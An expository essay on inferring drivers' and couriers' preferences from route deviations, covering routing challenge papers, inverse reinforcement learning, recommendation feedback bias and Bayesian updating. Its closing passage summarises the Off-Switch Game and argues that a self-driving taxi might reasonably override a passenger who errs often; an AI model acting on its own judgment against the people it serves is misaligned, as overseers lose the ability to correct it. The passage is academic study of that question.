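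Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, give further reason for doubt. Their model learned which zone name tends to follow which, and scored 0.0374. The same name could refer to a zone near Los Angeles on one route and near Seattle on another, yet training separate models for different places made little difference. Knowledge of parking or school traffic should differ between cities, so the model probably learned mostly general rules for ordering zones.

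A score for similarity to drivers' routes also penalises improvements on them. Drivers on Cook and colleagues' test routes missed 647 delivery windows. When the team required its program to respect those windows, the program's score got worse (from about 0.020 to 0.021) because its routes were less like the drivers', even though they might have been better for customers waiting at home.

Rashidi, Nourinejad and Roorda (2024), in *Generating Practical Last-mile Delivery Routes using a Data-informed Insertion Heuristic*, tried to score route quality directly by training a classifier to predict Amazon's ratings, which they also used to choose among candidate routes. They estimated that 63% of their routes would earn the high rating, a larger share than of the drivers' own routes, although the similarity score was a poor 0.122 and travel time was 12.7% longer than the drivers' at the median.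 But the classifier was right only about 70% of the time, and they used it both to help choose the routes and to rate them, so a route can score well because of the classifier's errors.

In *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, Dieter, Caron and Schryen (2023) used the Amazon data to train a neural network to predict the driver's order, then searched for a more efficient order that differed from it by no more than a set amount. They reasoned that drivers share useful knowledge but have different preferences, so patterns common to many drivers should mostly reflect knowledge.

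That assumption fails if drivers have preferences in common. Most couriers might like to finish nearby addresses first, as the Shanghai results suggest, and a network trained on all of them would learn this whether or not it saves time. The network's predictions were only slightly better than a rule of always going to the nearest unvisited customer in the zone. The network correctly predicted the next customer 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the rule. Its complete routes differed from the drivers' by an average of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means an identical order, and the rule's differed by 0.32.

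Dieter and colleagues scored each delivery order by combining travel and service time with a penalty for missing delivery windows, so lower scores were better. Their suggested orders scored about 4% lower than the order they predicted the driver would follow when they ignored the windows, and up to 28% lower when they penalised misses heavily. Small changes to the predicted order achieved most of this reduction, so firms might get much of the benefit from plans that drivers still recognise. But they calculated these scores without having anyone drive the new orders, and they say that only a field study could establish whether drivers would accept them.

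Deutsche Post has a more practical reason to copy its couriers, which is their local knowledge. In *Human-Centric Parcel Delivery at Deutsche Post with Operations Research and Machine Learning*, Arıkan, Kranz and colleagues (2023) used couriers' past routes to learn which stops should come before others, and added these rules as constraints on the planned route. In a talk on the same work, *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, Arikan and Witt say that couriers know, for example, where to park, when to visit a business, and which neighbour will take a parcel at what time.

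The company uses the planned routes to tell customers when to expect a parcel and to let them track it, so Arıkan and colleagues judged success by how well the routes predicted deliveries. For that purpose, the plan should match what the courier does. If she always delivers to the bakery at ten, a plan that has her there at eight gives the baker the wrong time, even if eight would be more efficient. Accurate predictions show that the software has learned what couriers do, which is useful whether or not they have chosen the best order.

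### Testing the order that nobody drove

Better records would solve part of the problem. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) contains planned and driven orders from two countries, with an identifier for each driver. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (2025) used more than 20,000 past routes to predict deviations and improved accuracy by 19% over earlier methods. With such data, researchers know the planned order and can predict when a courier will deviate from it, but they still don't know how long the plan would have taken on the days she deviated.

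Comparing couriers who followed the plan with those who changed it would not show whether changing it saves time. Suppose couriers follow the plan on ordinary days, when it takes 200 minutes, and change it only when roadworks block the way. Their changed routes take 230 minutes, but the planned order would have taken 250 on those days. Changing the order would then appear to add 30 minutes, when it actually saves 20.

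Dieter and colleagues propose a trial that gives some drivers ordinary optimised routes and others routes that take predicted driver behaviour into account. If drivers were assigned at random, the comparison would be fair and would show which kind of plan a firm should send out. It would not show whether couriers gain by changing a plan, since drivers in both groups could still change theirs.

To test whether couriers gain by changing the planned order, a firm could ask each courier for her intended order before she sets off. When it differs from the plan, the firm would randomly assign her to follow either the plan or her own order, though she could depart from either for safety. The two groups would then have similar roads, parcels and couriers, and some couriers would drive the planned order on days when they would otherwise have rejected it.

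The firm should record results for all couriers, including those who don't do as asked, and compare the groups as assigned. If it dropped the couriers who abandoned the plan, it would lose the days when the plan worked worst. Suppose 80% of those asked to follow the plan do so, everyone in the other group uses their own order, and the group assigned the plan takes eight minutes longer on average. Following the plan then adds an average of about ten minutes (8 ÷ 0.8) for those who follow it, provided that being asked has no effect on the 20% who don't follow it.

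Route time alone would not be enough to judge whether a courier's changes help. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite an estimate that 10–15% of packages need to be delivered again, often because of a wrong address or a failed attempt. A courier who takes 20 minutes longer but finds four more people at home may save the firm time overall, if each repeat visit would take more than five minutes. The firm should also count failed deliveries, missed delivery windows and complaints, and include the cost of repeat visits on later days.

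Such a trial need not be large. The total time of Amazon's training routes had a standard deviation of 48 minutes. With that variation, a firm would need about 360 routes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-minute difference at the usual significance level. The soft-drink company ran about 150 routes a day, and crews left the plan on three-quarters of them, so it could collect enough routes in about a week. A longer trial could compare new couriers with experienced ones, and familiar areas with unfamiliar ones. The firm could then let couriers change the order where doing so had saved time.

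## Inferring what drivers value from the routes they take

A delivery firm can test whether its couriers save time when they change the planned route, but drivers also care about tolls, dark streets and awkward turns. Software that recommends routes has to put a number on each of these, such as how many extra minutes someone would drive to avoid an unlit lane. Companies can ask drivers for their reasons or estimate the numbers from the routes they take.

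### The reasons drivers give

Samson and Sumi used four categories to sort the reasons their 17 drivers gave for deviating. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because drivers often gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of the 153 deviations |
|---|---|
| The route was impractical, for example because of a toll or a long way round | 94% |
| Conditions on the road differed from what the driver expected | 34% |
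| The road seemed unsuitable, for example narrow, dark or crowded | 27% |
| Previous experience, including unfamiliarity with the road | 1% |

The last figure is doubtful because Samson and Sumi describe avoiding unfamiliar roads as common on commutes, and elsewhere they attribute 12.4% of deviations to unfamiliarity. The largest group is too broad to help an advisor much, since it includes both drivers who refused to pay a toll and drivers who disliked a winding route.

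The drivers also disagreed about what makes a road good. One left a main road with traffic lights at every intersection for a small road beside it, while another avoided a small road because he had been stuck there. Two drivers rejected a roundabout route because they could make a U-turn instead, but a third stayed on an unfamiliar road because it let him avoid one. A driver who refused a narrow back street explained that he was in a rental car, so he might have accepted the same street in his own car.

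Some of the information drivers needed was unrelated to their preferences. Cities in Metro Manila ban certain vehicles from public roads at certain hours, and the rules differ by city. One participant had been in an Uber whose driver hesitated to follow Waze into a neighbouring city because he did not know whether his car was allowed there. If he had turned back, it would have been wrong to infer that he disliked that city's roads.

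What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Samson and Sumi cite a web survey by Pfleging and colleagues in which drivers most often said they consider whether a route is the fastest. When the same survey showed them a navigation screen and asked them to pick a route home from work, 49% chose the most fuel-efficient route and only 18% the fastest. None of Samson and Sumi's drivers mentioned fuel consumption as a reason, possibly because their apps did not offer a fuel-efficient route. Answers therefore depend on how researchers ask and what the screen shows, which is one reason to look at drivers' choices.

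### From routes to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what someone values from the sequence of choices they make. Given behaviour such as a month of driving, it searches for a reward that would explain that behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward.

The researcher first describes each route by its features, such as minutes of driving, kilometres of motorway and number of left turns. The route's utility *U*, or how attractive it is to the driver, is a weighted sum of those features:

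*U* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Each *f* is the amount of a feature on the route, and each *w* is that feature's weight, which is negative if the driver dislikes it. People do not always take the route with the highest utility, so the model gives each route a probability proportional to exp(*U*), or *e* to the power of *U*. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's model of couriers in Shanghai does the same for stops.

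The commuter can take the main road in 24 minutes or the side streets, which include a dark lane, in 20. Suppose each minute has a weight of −0.25 and the lane has an unknown weight of −*b*. The utility is then −5 − *b* for the side streets and −6 for the main road. She takes the side streets on 38 of 100 trips.

If *b*, the penalty for the lane, is 0, the model predicts that she will take the side streets 73 times. That is too many, so the algorithm raises *b*. The prediction is 50 at *b* = 1, still too many, and 27 at *b* = 2, too few. At *b* = 1.5 it is 38, which matches what she did. Since the penalty for a minute of driving is 0.25, she dislikes the lane about as much as six extra minutes of driving.

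With many features, the algorithm adjusts all their penalties at once. It raises the penalty on any feature that appears more often in the model's predicted routes than in the real ones, and lowers it on any that appears less often. It stops when the expected amount of each feature in the predicted routes matches the amount observed in the real ones.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) explain in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* why matching these totals is not enough. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match both figures by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and drives in circles on that one. Their *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) solves this by choosing the probabilities that match the totals while otherwise spreading trips as evenly as possible over the available routes.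 Entropy measures that evenness. The exponential formula follows from this choice and gives routes with equal utility the same probability.

A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination. At each junction it adds up the exponentials for all the routes onward and uses the sums to calculate the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start to calculate how often drivers would use each road under the model.

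Other methods compare only the best route available after each turn. If three routes are equally good and two of them share a road out of town before they split, the maximum entropy method gives each route a probability of one third. A method that compares turns gives one half to the route with its own road and one quarter to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw, because the probabilities depend on where the routes happen to branch. But if the two overlapping routes differ only in the last 50 metres, most drivers would think of them as one route, and the unequal probabilities would be more realistic. Transport researchers have developed several corrections for overlapping routes, which Tran and colleagues describe in their review of the field.

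### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in about three months. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted the model to a fifth of the rest. The model's 22 features described the type, speed and number of lanes of each road and the sharpness of each turn.

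On the 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The model's route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route.

Those gains may not come from drivers' tastes. The researchers estimated the fastest route from each road's length and speed category, which left out time spent waiting to turn. If the model assigns a high penalty to left turns, drivers may dislike them, or the turns may take longer than estimated. A company that only wants to predict routes can ignore the difference unless waiting times change. If the city installs a signal that removes the wait, drivers who avoided turning left there to save time would start doing so, while those who dislike left turns would still avoid it.

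*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and a separate cost for each stretch of road to its model. The share of trips that matched on at least 90% of their distance rose to 61%. This version was also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

### Google's model of 110 million drives

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the same approach on a far larger scale. Barnes and colleagues trained their model on 110 million routes and evaluated it on another 10 million, all from one two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres and covered about 100 road segments. A prediction counted as an exact match only if every segment was right.

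Worldwide, the fastest route exactly matched 38.9% of real drives. Adding the hand-set penalties raised this to 42.8%, and the learned model reached 49.6%. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes, measured as shared road divided by all the road in either route, was higher, at 65% for the fastest route, 69% with penalties and 72% for the learned model.

Before training the worldwide model, the team compared simpler versions in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo and Syracuse, and the results help show where the improvement came from.

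| Model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| Neural network using general features, such as road type and surface | 46.3% |
| Separate weight for each link in the road network | 49.3% |
| Both | 50.3% |

General features alone produced a gain of 3.5 points over hand-set penalties, and weights for individual links alone produced 6.5, compared with a total gain of 7.6. So a model could achieve most of the improvement by learning only that drivers use a particular road more or less than expected, without learning why. The reason could be a pleasant view, a mistake on the map or years of advice to go that way.

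The choice of learning algorithm mattered much less. Calculating probabilities over every possible route is slow, so Barnes and colleagues calculated them only for the next ten steps and assumed that the driver would take the best route after that. This matched 50.3% of drives, compared with 50.1% for the full maximum entropy method, and training was 70% faster. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for this.

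They also found that a model trained on one region did worse in others, and they interpret this as evidence of local preferences. Drivers in Cairo and Cologne may well want different things. Map errors could also explain the result, because they vary from place to place, and a model that learns to correct one city's map would lose that advantage elsewhere.

### The gate in Nottingham

The routes people drive can expose map errors, as they did for a Nottingham road that Google's map wrongly marked as private. The model at first predicted that most people would take the long, narrow detour. More of them drove through the open gate than predicted, so training added a large reward to that one link, which offset the penalty for the private marking.

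A model with only general features could not have made this correction. To explain why drivers went through the gate, it would have had to lower the penalty on private roads in general or raise the penalty on long, narrow roads. Lowering the penalty on private roads would have treated a map error in Nottingham as a preference for driving on private property, and could have sent drivers up driveways elsewhere.

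A weight on a single link avoids this problem but still does not show why drivers take or avoid the link. In Spokane, the map marked a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. Drivers went another way, and the model learned a large negative weight for the blocked link, as it would have for an open road that everyone disliked. In Syracuse, the model learned to favour a road that is occasionally closed. That helps on most days, but it makes the app more likely to send drivers to the road when it is closed.

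Tran and colleagues argue that a road nobody can use should be removed from the available choices, because an app could still recommend it under any finite penalty. Suppose the penalty for the blocked road in Spokane equals a 20-minute delay. If a crash adds 25 minutes to every other route, the app will send drivers towards the posts blocking the road.

Barnes and colleagues chose these examples by looking for the largest link weights in each area, so they do not show how often a large weight means a map error. They do suggest having someone check the map wherever a weight is unusually large. If the map is wrong, the company can correct it for everyone and remove the weight. Otherwise, drivers may know something about the road that the map's categories leave out.

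### Different values that produce the same routes

Even with a perfect map, many sets of weights can explain the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every weight is zero, so all routes are equally good and any route the driver took was optimal.

The maximum entropy method rules out that explanation for a driver who clearly favours some routes, but it can leave others. The inference about the commuter depended on assuming a penalty of 0.25 per minute. Her 38 trips on the side streets fit equally well with penalties of 0.10 per minute and 0.90 for the lane, which make the lane as bad as nine minutes of driving, or with 0.50 per minute and 2.50 for the lane, which make it as bad as five.

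Trips on days with different traffic would distinguish these explanations. On mornings when the side streets save 12 minutes instead of four, the model predicts that she will take them 57% of the time if each minute has a weight of 0.10, 82% if the weight is 0.25 and 97% if it is 0.50. An advisor that only observes her making the same choice under the same conditions cannot learn how she trades time against darkness, however many trips it records.

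Other ambiguities remain whatever the traffic. Tran and colleagues note that multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices if the randomness in those choices grows in proportion. A driver with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore look the same as one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. The ratio between two weights is more informative, so it helps to express the lane's disadvantage in minutes.

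Rewards can also move from one road to another without affecting any choice. If we add a three-minute penalty to every road into the old town and a three-minute bonus to every road out, a route that passes through gains and loses the same amount. Every route that ends in the old town becomes three minutes worse, so their order stays the same. The change is harmless if the weights are used only to rank routes on the existing network, but a planner who interpreted them as preferences might conclude that people dislike entering the old town.

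Habit and ignorance are harder to deal with, because treating them as preferences can lead to bad advice. A driver might always take the main road although the side streets are four minutes quicker. She may prefer wide roads, believe the side streets are slower, or never have thought about it. If she prefers wide roads, the app should recommend the main road. If she is mistaken about the times, it should show her both times, and if she is acting from habit, it could suggest the side streets before she sets off. A model that treats all her choices as preferences would recommend the main road in all three cases and might never mention that she could save four minutes.

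Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they make decisions, and that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A driver who always picks the best route for her tastes would take the same routes as a driver with the opposite tastes who always picks the worst. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how people choose. The maximum entropy method assumes that people are more likely to take a route the better it is for them, which is reasonable on average but false for a driver who does not know that the better route exists.

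Some evidence can help test that assumption. If the driver switches as soon as the app shows her the two times, she probably had not known about the difference. If she tries the side streets during a week of roadworks and keeps using them afterwards, her earlier choice probably did not reflect a strong preference. Some of Samson and Sumi's drivers kept to a familiar route even though the app showed a later arrival time, so not knowing the forecast cannot explain their choice. They may not have believed it, or they may have thought a familiar drive was worth the extra minutes.

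### When earlier advice shapes the data

Google's training routes came from people using turn-by-turn navigation, some of whom took a road because the app recommended it. Tran and colleagues note that a platform selected these routes, so they may not reveal what the population prefers.

Suppose that, without advice, 70 of 100 drivers would cross a river by the bridge and 30 by the tunnel. The two routes take the same time, but the app penalizes the bridge too heavily and recommends the tunnel to everyone. If 60 drivers follow the advice and the other 40 split 70 to 30 as before, 28 take the bridge and 72 take the tunnel.

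A model that treats these as free choices would infer that drivers prefer the tunnel. If each extra minute lowers a route's utility by 0.25, the model would estimate that drivers would accept 3.8 extra minutes to take the tunnel. From the choices drivers made without advice, it would have estimated that they would accept 3.4 extra minutes to take the bridge. The error also sustains itself, because the new model recommends the tunnel again and the next set of drives appears to confirm that drivers prefer it.

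If only 20 of the drivers had followed the advice, 56 would have taken the bridge. The model would have underestimated their preference for the bridge but still recommended it. In this example, the inferred preference reverses when more than about 29% of drivers follow the advice. Data from drives can therefore correct a bad recommendation if enough people ignore it, as they may have done at the gate in Nottingham. This is least likely where drivers depend most on the app, such as in an unfamiliar city.

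As in Amap's tests on past drives, Google's model may have scored well partly because it resembled the app that had advised the drivers. But Barnes and colleagues used travel times based on past traffic instead of live forecasts, so their models might all fail to predict the route of a driver who followed the app around a crash. For both reasons, the 49.6% score doesn't measure how many people would follow the new model's advice or how many people's preferences it predicts correctly.

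The company needs to record what the app recommended, but that alone doesn't fix the problem. If the company knows that it recommended the tunnel to everyone and that 28% took the bridge, it still can't tell whether 60% of drivers complied and 70% preferred the bridge, or 20% complied and 35% preferred the bridge. Both combinations put 28% of drivers on the bridge.

The company could help distinguish them by recommending the bridge to a randomly chosen half of the drivers and the tunnel to the other half. In the original example, 88% of drivers would take the bridge if the app recommended it, and 28% would take the bridge if the app recommended the tunnel. The recommendation therefore changes the route of 60% of drivers. Another 28% take the bridge whatever the app recommends, and 12% always take the tunnel.

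Among the 40% of drivers whose route does not depend on the advice, 70% choose the bridge. The other 60% take whichever route the app recommends, so the experiment does not show what they would choose without advice. They may have the same preferences as the first group, or they may follow the advice because they have no preference.

To infer what drivers value from their routes, researchers need trips without a recommendation. An app could show some drivers both routes with their times, in random order and without highlighting either. It could also record ordinary drives without navigation, with the driver's permission. Those drives would be a biased sample, because people tend to switch navigation off on roads they know, and they may have learned their usual routes from earlier advice. The Pittsburgh data come closer to unguided driving, since the researchers' loggers only recorded positions,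 but they come from taxi drivers, who sometimes have a financial reason to take a longer route.

Such experiments need not inconvenience anyone much, because a company could randomise only between routes that have no known hazards and whose forecast times differ by no more than a minute. With 1,000 trips in each group, it could measure the effect of the recommendation in the bridge example to within about 3.5 percentage points. It would still need other data to learn how drivers make larger trade-offs, such as ten minutes against a toll. Changes in traffic provide some of that data.

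### Different drivers and different trips

A single set of weights for all drivers may not describe any of them. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who regularly drove in Pittsburgh which of seven routes they would take between two familiar places in each of six situations, such as the morning rush hour and just after snowfall. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation. Only six students chose the same route in all six situations, while 11 used two routes and four used three.

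The students also rated how much they liked exploring unfamiliar areas, from 1 (strong dislike) to 5 (strong liking). Nine disliked it, eight liked it and four did not care. The average was 2.95, almost exactly neutral, so a model with the same weights for all 21 students would set the weight for unfamiliarity near zero, even though it mattered to 17 of them.

Averages can also hide changes between trips. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), Zhao and Liang let the reward for each move depend on the context of the trip, including its destination. A driver might, for example, mind small streets less when she is nearly home. Their model predicted the routes of taxis in Shanghai better than conventional choice models, including routes to destinations that were not in the training data. Tran and colleagues caution that this does not prove the same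 rewards would apply in another city or after a change in policy.

Their review of work up to August 2026 finds that the evidence on routes is strongest for planning across large networks, rewards that depend on context, and inference from incomplete GPS records. The evidence is thinner on whether models can separate preferences from constraints, work on a different road network, or predict how drivers respond to a real change, such as a new toll. They give the example of a commuter who avoids a tolled road. She may care about the price, have to reach a school by a deadline, lack access to a vehicle, not know about the road, or be avoiding congestion caused by other drivers, or the GPS record may have a gap. A sufficiently flexible model could treat all six explanations as preferences.

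They recommend recording closures and legal restrictions separately, giving explicit weights to factors such as time and cost, and using a neural network only for what those leave unexplained. They also propose a demanding test: fit a model before a toll or closure takes effect, then predict the new routes without refitting it. Lighting the commuter's lane would be a small version of that test. A model that attributes her choice of the main road to darkness predicts that she will start using the side streets, but a model that attributes it to habit predicts no change.

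Tran and colleagues recommend personalising models by sharing information between drivers while allowing for individual differences, because most drivers' records are too short to support a separate model for each. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) attempts to reproduce individual drivers' routes, and notes that most learning-based methods still focus on the probabilities of routes between two places, choices of the next road or hidden rewards.

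Personalised models for ride-hailing have concentrated on whether drivers accept ride requests, rather than on which routes they take. Mai, Gao and Cats (2025), in *Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks*, estimate what influences each driver's decision. A hypernetwork is a neural network that generates the weights of another model, in this case one for each driver. Mai and colleagues train several on different parts of the data and combine them, which makes the results less dependent on a few unusual trips. They tested the method on real data and used it to show which features of a request matter most to each driver.

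A trip request is easier to analyse than a route because the platform has a record of what it offered and whether the driver accepted. But a driver who declines a short trip may dislike short trips or may expect a better offer within a minute. To extend a model of requests to routes, the platform would also need to know which roads the driver considered, and whether she chose the one she liked best or the one her passenger was least likely to complain about.

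## How an advisor should update after an override

After the commuter leaves the recommended route and takes another road to work, the app still has to recommend a route the next day. It could correct its map, change its estimate of what she likes, ask her what happened, or change nothing. It can't run an experiment every time a driver leaves its route, so the best choice depends on how probable each explanation of her turn is.

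### Dividing a deviation among its causes

Bayes' rule gives those probabilities. Each cause has a prior, which is its probability before new evidence arrives. The advisor multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the new evidence if that cause is true. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results, called posteriors, add up to 1.

Suppose that, based on similar junctions, there is a 5% chance that the map is out of date, for example because a road has closed, a 35% chance that the commuter has a hidden preference, a 40% chance that she acted from habit or distrust of the app, and a 20% chance that she missed the turn.

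The next two drivers also leave the route at that junction. If the map is stale, each driver has a 90% chance of leaving. If the commuter left because of a preference or a habit, some others will share it, so the chance is 30%. If she missed an ordinary turn, the chance is 5%. If the two drivers act independently, the chance that both leave is 81%, 9% or 0.25%, respectively.

| Cause of the commuter's deviation | Prior | Likelihood of two more deviations | Product | Posterior |
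|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale map | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0405 | 0.37 |
| Hidden preference | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.0315 | 0.29 |
| Habit or distrust | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.0360 | 0.33 |
| Missed turn | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

A missed turn is now almost ruled out. An outdated map is more than seven times as probable as before, but the map is still more likely right than wrong.

The result depends on the invented likelihoods. If the junction is so confusing that 40% of drivers miss the turn, a missed turn is still 23% likely to be the explanation, and the probability of a stale map falls to 29%. The result also assumes that the drivers deviated independently. If the third driver was just following the second, their two deviations count as one, and the probability of a stale map is only 16%.

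A driver who stays on the route can be more informative than one who leaves it. Each further deviation triples the odds that the map is stale rather than that drivers are acting on preference or habit (0.9 ÷ 0.3), but each driver who stays on the route divides those odds by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1). If a fourth driver follows the recommended road, the probability of a stale map drops from 37% to 8%. An app that logged only deviations would miss this evidence.

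### Evidence that separates the causes

Other drivers' deviations do not help to tell whether the commuter deviated because of her preferences or her habits. Other drivers were equally likely to leave the route in either case, so the two causes kept the same ratio in the table.

On quiet roads there may be no other drivers to learn from. *Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018) found that after cars had driven a distance equal to the length of the whole road network, they had covered only about 10% of its segments, and after 175 times that distance, about 48%. An empty road could therefore be closed or just rarely used. The paper proposes looking for roads where traffic suddenly stops, and for empty roads so central that they should have some traffic.

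An advisor can tell whether a driver distrusts the app in general or has a problem with one place by looking at what the driver does elsewhere. A Tesla owner in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) never used Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, on one freeway corner where the map was wrong. The owner switched it off before the corner and on again afterwards. Only the rest of the drive shows that the owner didn't distrust Autopilot in general.

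Suppose the road the commuter avoided was a dark lane, and a week later she avoids another one in a town she has never visited. The chance of this might be 80% if she dislikes dark lanes, 20% if she was acting from habit or distrust, and 10% if the first deviation came from a stale map or a missed turn. Updating the posteriors in the table with these numbers raises the probability of a preference from 29% to 69%.

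The outcome of the trip is mainly useful for testing the map. If cars that take the recommended road turn round halfway, something is probably blocking the way. The advisor learns much less from a slow trip on the commuter's own road, because she might accept the extra minutes out of either preference or habit.

The app could also ask her. Waze lets drivers report a map problem by choosing a category, such as an incorrect turn or a missing road, and adding a comment for the people who edit the map (*Report a map issue*). Asking takes some of the driver's attention, so the app should wait until she has parked and ask only if the answer could change its advice. "Was the road blocked?" would be worth asking at 37%. The company also has to use the answers. One user in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) complained of reporting a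 major error on a busy tourist route many times without result.

### Learning from the route taken

If the driver probably left the recommended route because of a preference, the app can adjust the weights it uses to rank her routes. Inverse reinforcement learning does this using a large collection of trips. A simpler method, coactive learning, makes a small correction after each trip.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) developed the method with examples such as web search. If a user clicks on the second and fourth results, the search engine infers that she would have preferred a list with those two at the top. That list is better than the one she saw, but it may not be the best possible one. Similarly, the route a driver chooses can be better than the recommended one without being the best in the city.

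The rule adds the features of the route taken to the weights and subtracts those of the route shown:

new weights = old weights + step × (features of route taken − features of route shown)

Suppose the app gives each minute a weight of −1 and each turn a weight of −0.2. It recommends a route that takes 20 minutes and has 8 turns, which scores −21.6. The commuter instead takes a route that takes 23 minutes and has 2 turns, which scores −23.4. Her route has 3 more minutes and 6 fewer turns, so the feature difference is (3, −6). With a step size of 0.05, the weights change by (0.15, −0.30), to −0.85 for a minute and −0.50 for a turn.

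The route shown now scores −21.0 and the route she took scores −20.55, so the app would recommend her route next time. The update raised the value of avoiding a turn from 12 seconds of driving to about 35. Her choice suggests a value of at least 30 seconds, since she drove three extra minutes to avoid six turns.

Shivaswamy and Joachims use a step of 1 and start with all weights at zero. With a step of 1, the same trip would have changed the weights to 2 for a minute and −6.2 for a turn, and the app would have begun to favour longer drives. Later corrections would fix this, but a company that already has sensible weights should take smaller steps.

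The method comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the difference in utility between the best available route and the one the app shows. Over *T* trips,

average regret ≤ (average slack) / α + 2*R*‖*w*‖ / (α√*T*)

Here α measures the driver's corrections as a fraction of the possible improvement. If the best route is ten minutes better than the one shown and hers is three minutes better, the fraction is 0.3. Slack measures how far her corrections fall short of α. *R* is an upper limit on the size of a route's list of features, and ‖*w*‖ is the size of the driver's true weights.

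If there is no slack, average regret shrinks towards zero, even though the app never measures how much she liked any route. Progress is slow because halving the second term takes four times as many trips. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no method of this kind can beat that rate in general. If a company updates the weights only once every 100 trips, the second term grows tenfold.

The guarantee assumes that the driver's utility is a weighted sum of features the app records, and that her true weights stay the same. If she minds turns only when it rains, no fixed weight for turns will be right. The guarantee also assumes that she and the app have the same goal, which is false when a platform recommends a system-optimal route. It allows for corrections that sometimes make the route worse, but these mistakes add slack to the bound, which doesn't shrink with more trips. In a test on search results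 whose ratings no weighted sum could fit exactly, regret levelled off above zero.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour provides good corrections, using records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. The ranking inferred from a student's clicks was better than the original on about 60% of queries, worse on about 10%, and identical on most of the rest. The clicks remained informative for students who saw Google's top ten results in reverse order. This is encouraging for search, but a driver who deviates by accident can't go back as easily as someone who clicks on the wrong link.

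### When the driver only missed a turn

Suppose the commuter meant to take the 20-minute route but missed a turn and ended up on the 23-minute one. The features are the same as before, so the rule makes the same update, and the next day the app recommends the longer route. By her true values, that route is worse by the equivalent of 1.8 minutes. If she trusts the app and follows it, her compliance will look like agreement with the new weights, so the app won't correct them and she could lose that much every day.

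Such mistakes also weaken the guarantee. If one trip in ten includes a missed turn that adds four minutes, the average slack could be 0.4 minutes a trip. With α at 0.5, the bound on average regret could then never fall below 0.8 minutes, no matter how many trips the app recorded.

A simple remedy is to multiply the step by the probability that the driver was expressing a preference. With the table's probability of 29%, the weights would move only to about −0.96 and −0.29, and the recommended route would stay the same. It would take three such deviations to reverse the ranking, and by then the app would have more evidence about whether they reflected her preferences.

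The app can get some of that evidence within a minute by offering her an easy way back to the route. Suppose 20% of drivers who miss a turn would decline the offer, compared with 90% of those who left the route for another reason. If the commuter declines, the probability that she missed the turn falls from 20% to about 5%. An app that immediately reroutes her along the new road never collects this evidence.

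If an advisor updated its estimate of the driver's preferences after a road closure, it would wrongly attribute her detour to a dislike of turns and change her recommendations all over the city. An advisor that is unsure why she deviated therefore has a reason to keep its correction local, as a weight on a single link did for the gate in Nottingham.

### Obeying the driver or inferring what she wants

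An advisor's learned model of a person's preferences might sometimes be a better guide to what she wants than her latest instruction. Researchers who study control of AI systems have asked when a machine should defer to the person in such cases. A navigation app can only keep telling a driver to turn back, but a self-driving car could stay on its route even when told to change it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot designed to do what is best for a human but unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. If she stops it exactly when the plan would make her worse off, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better when the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good for her and some to its being bad, because it learns from her decision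 which is true.

Suppose a self-driving taxi could take a shortcut that has a 75% chance of benefiting the passenger by the equivalent of four minutes saved and a 25% chance of harming her by the equivalent of six minutes lost, perhaps because she feels unsafe on one of the streets. The average gain is 1.5 minutes if the taxi takes the shortcut without asking, and 3 minutes if she can veto it and always judges correctly.

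But she may judge wrongly. Each percentage point in her error rate reduces the value of asking by 0.045 minutes, so the taxi should defer to her as long as she errs less than a third of the time. If the taxi is 95% sure that the shortcut is good for her, the limit falls to about 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude that the case for deference generally depends on the machine's uncertainty and on the person being reasonably good at choosing what is best for her. They say, for example, that a car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

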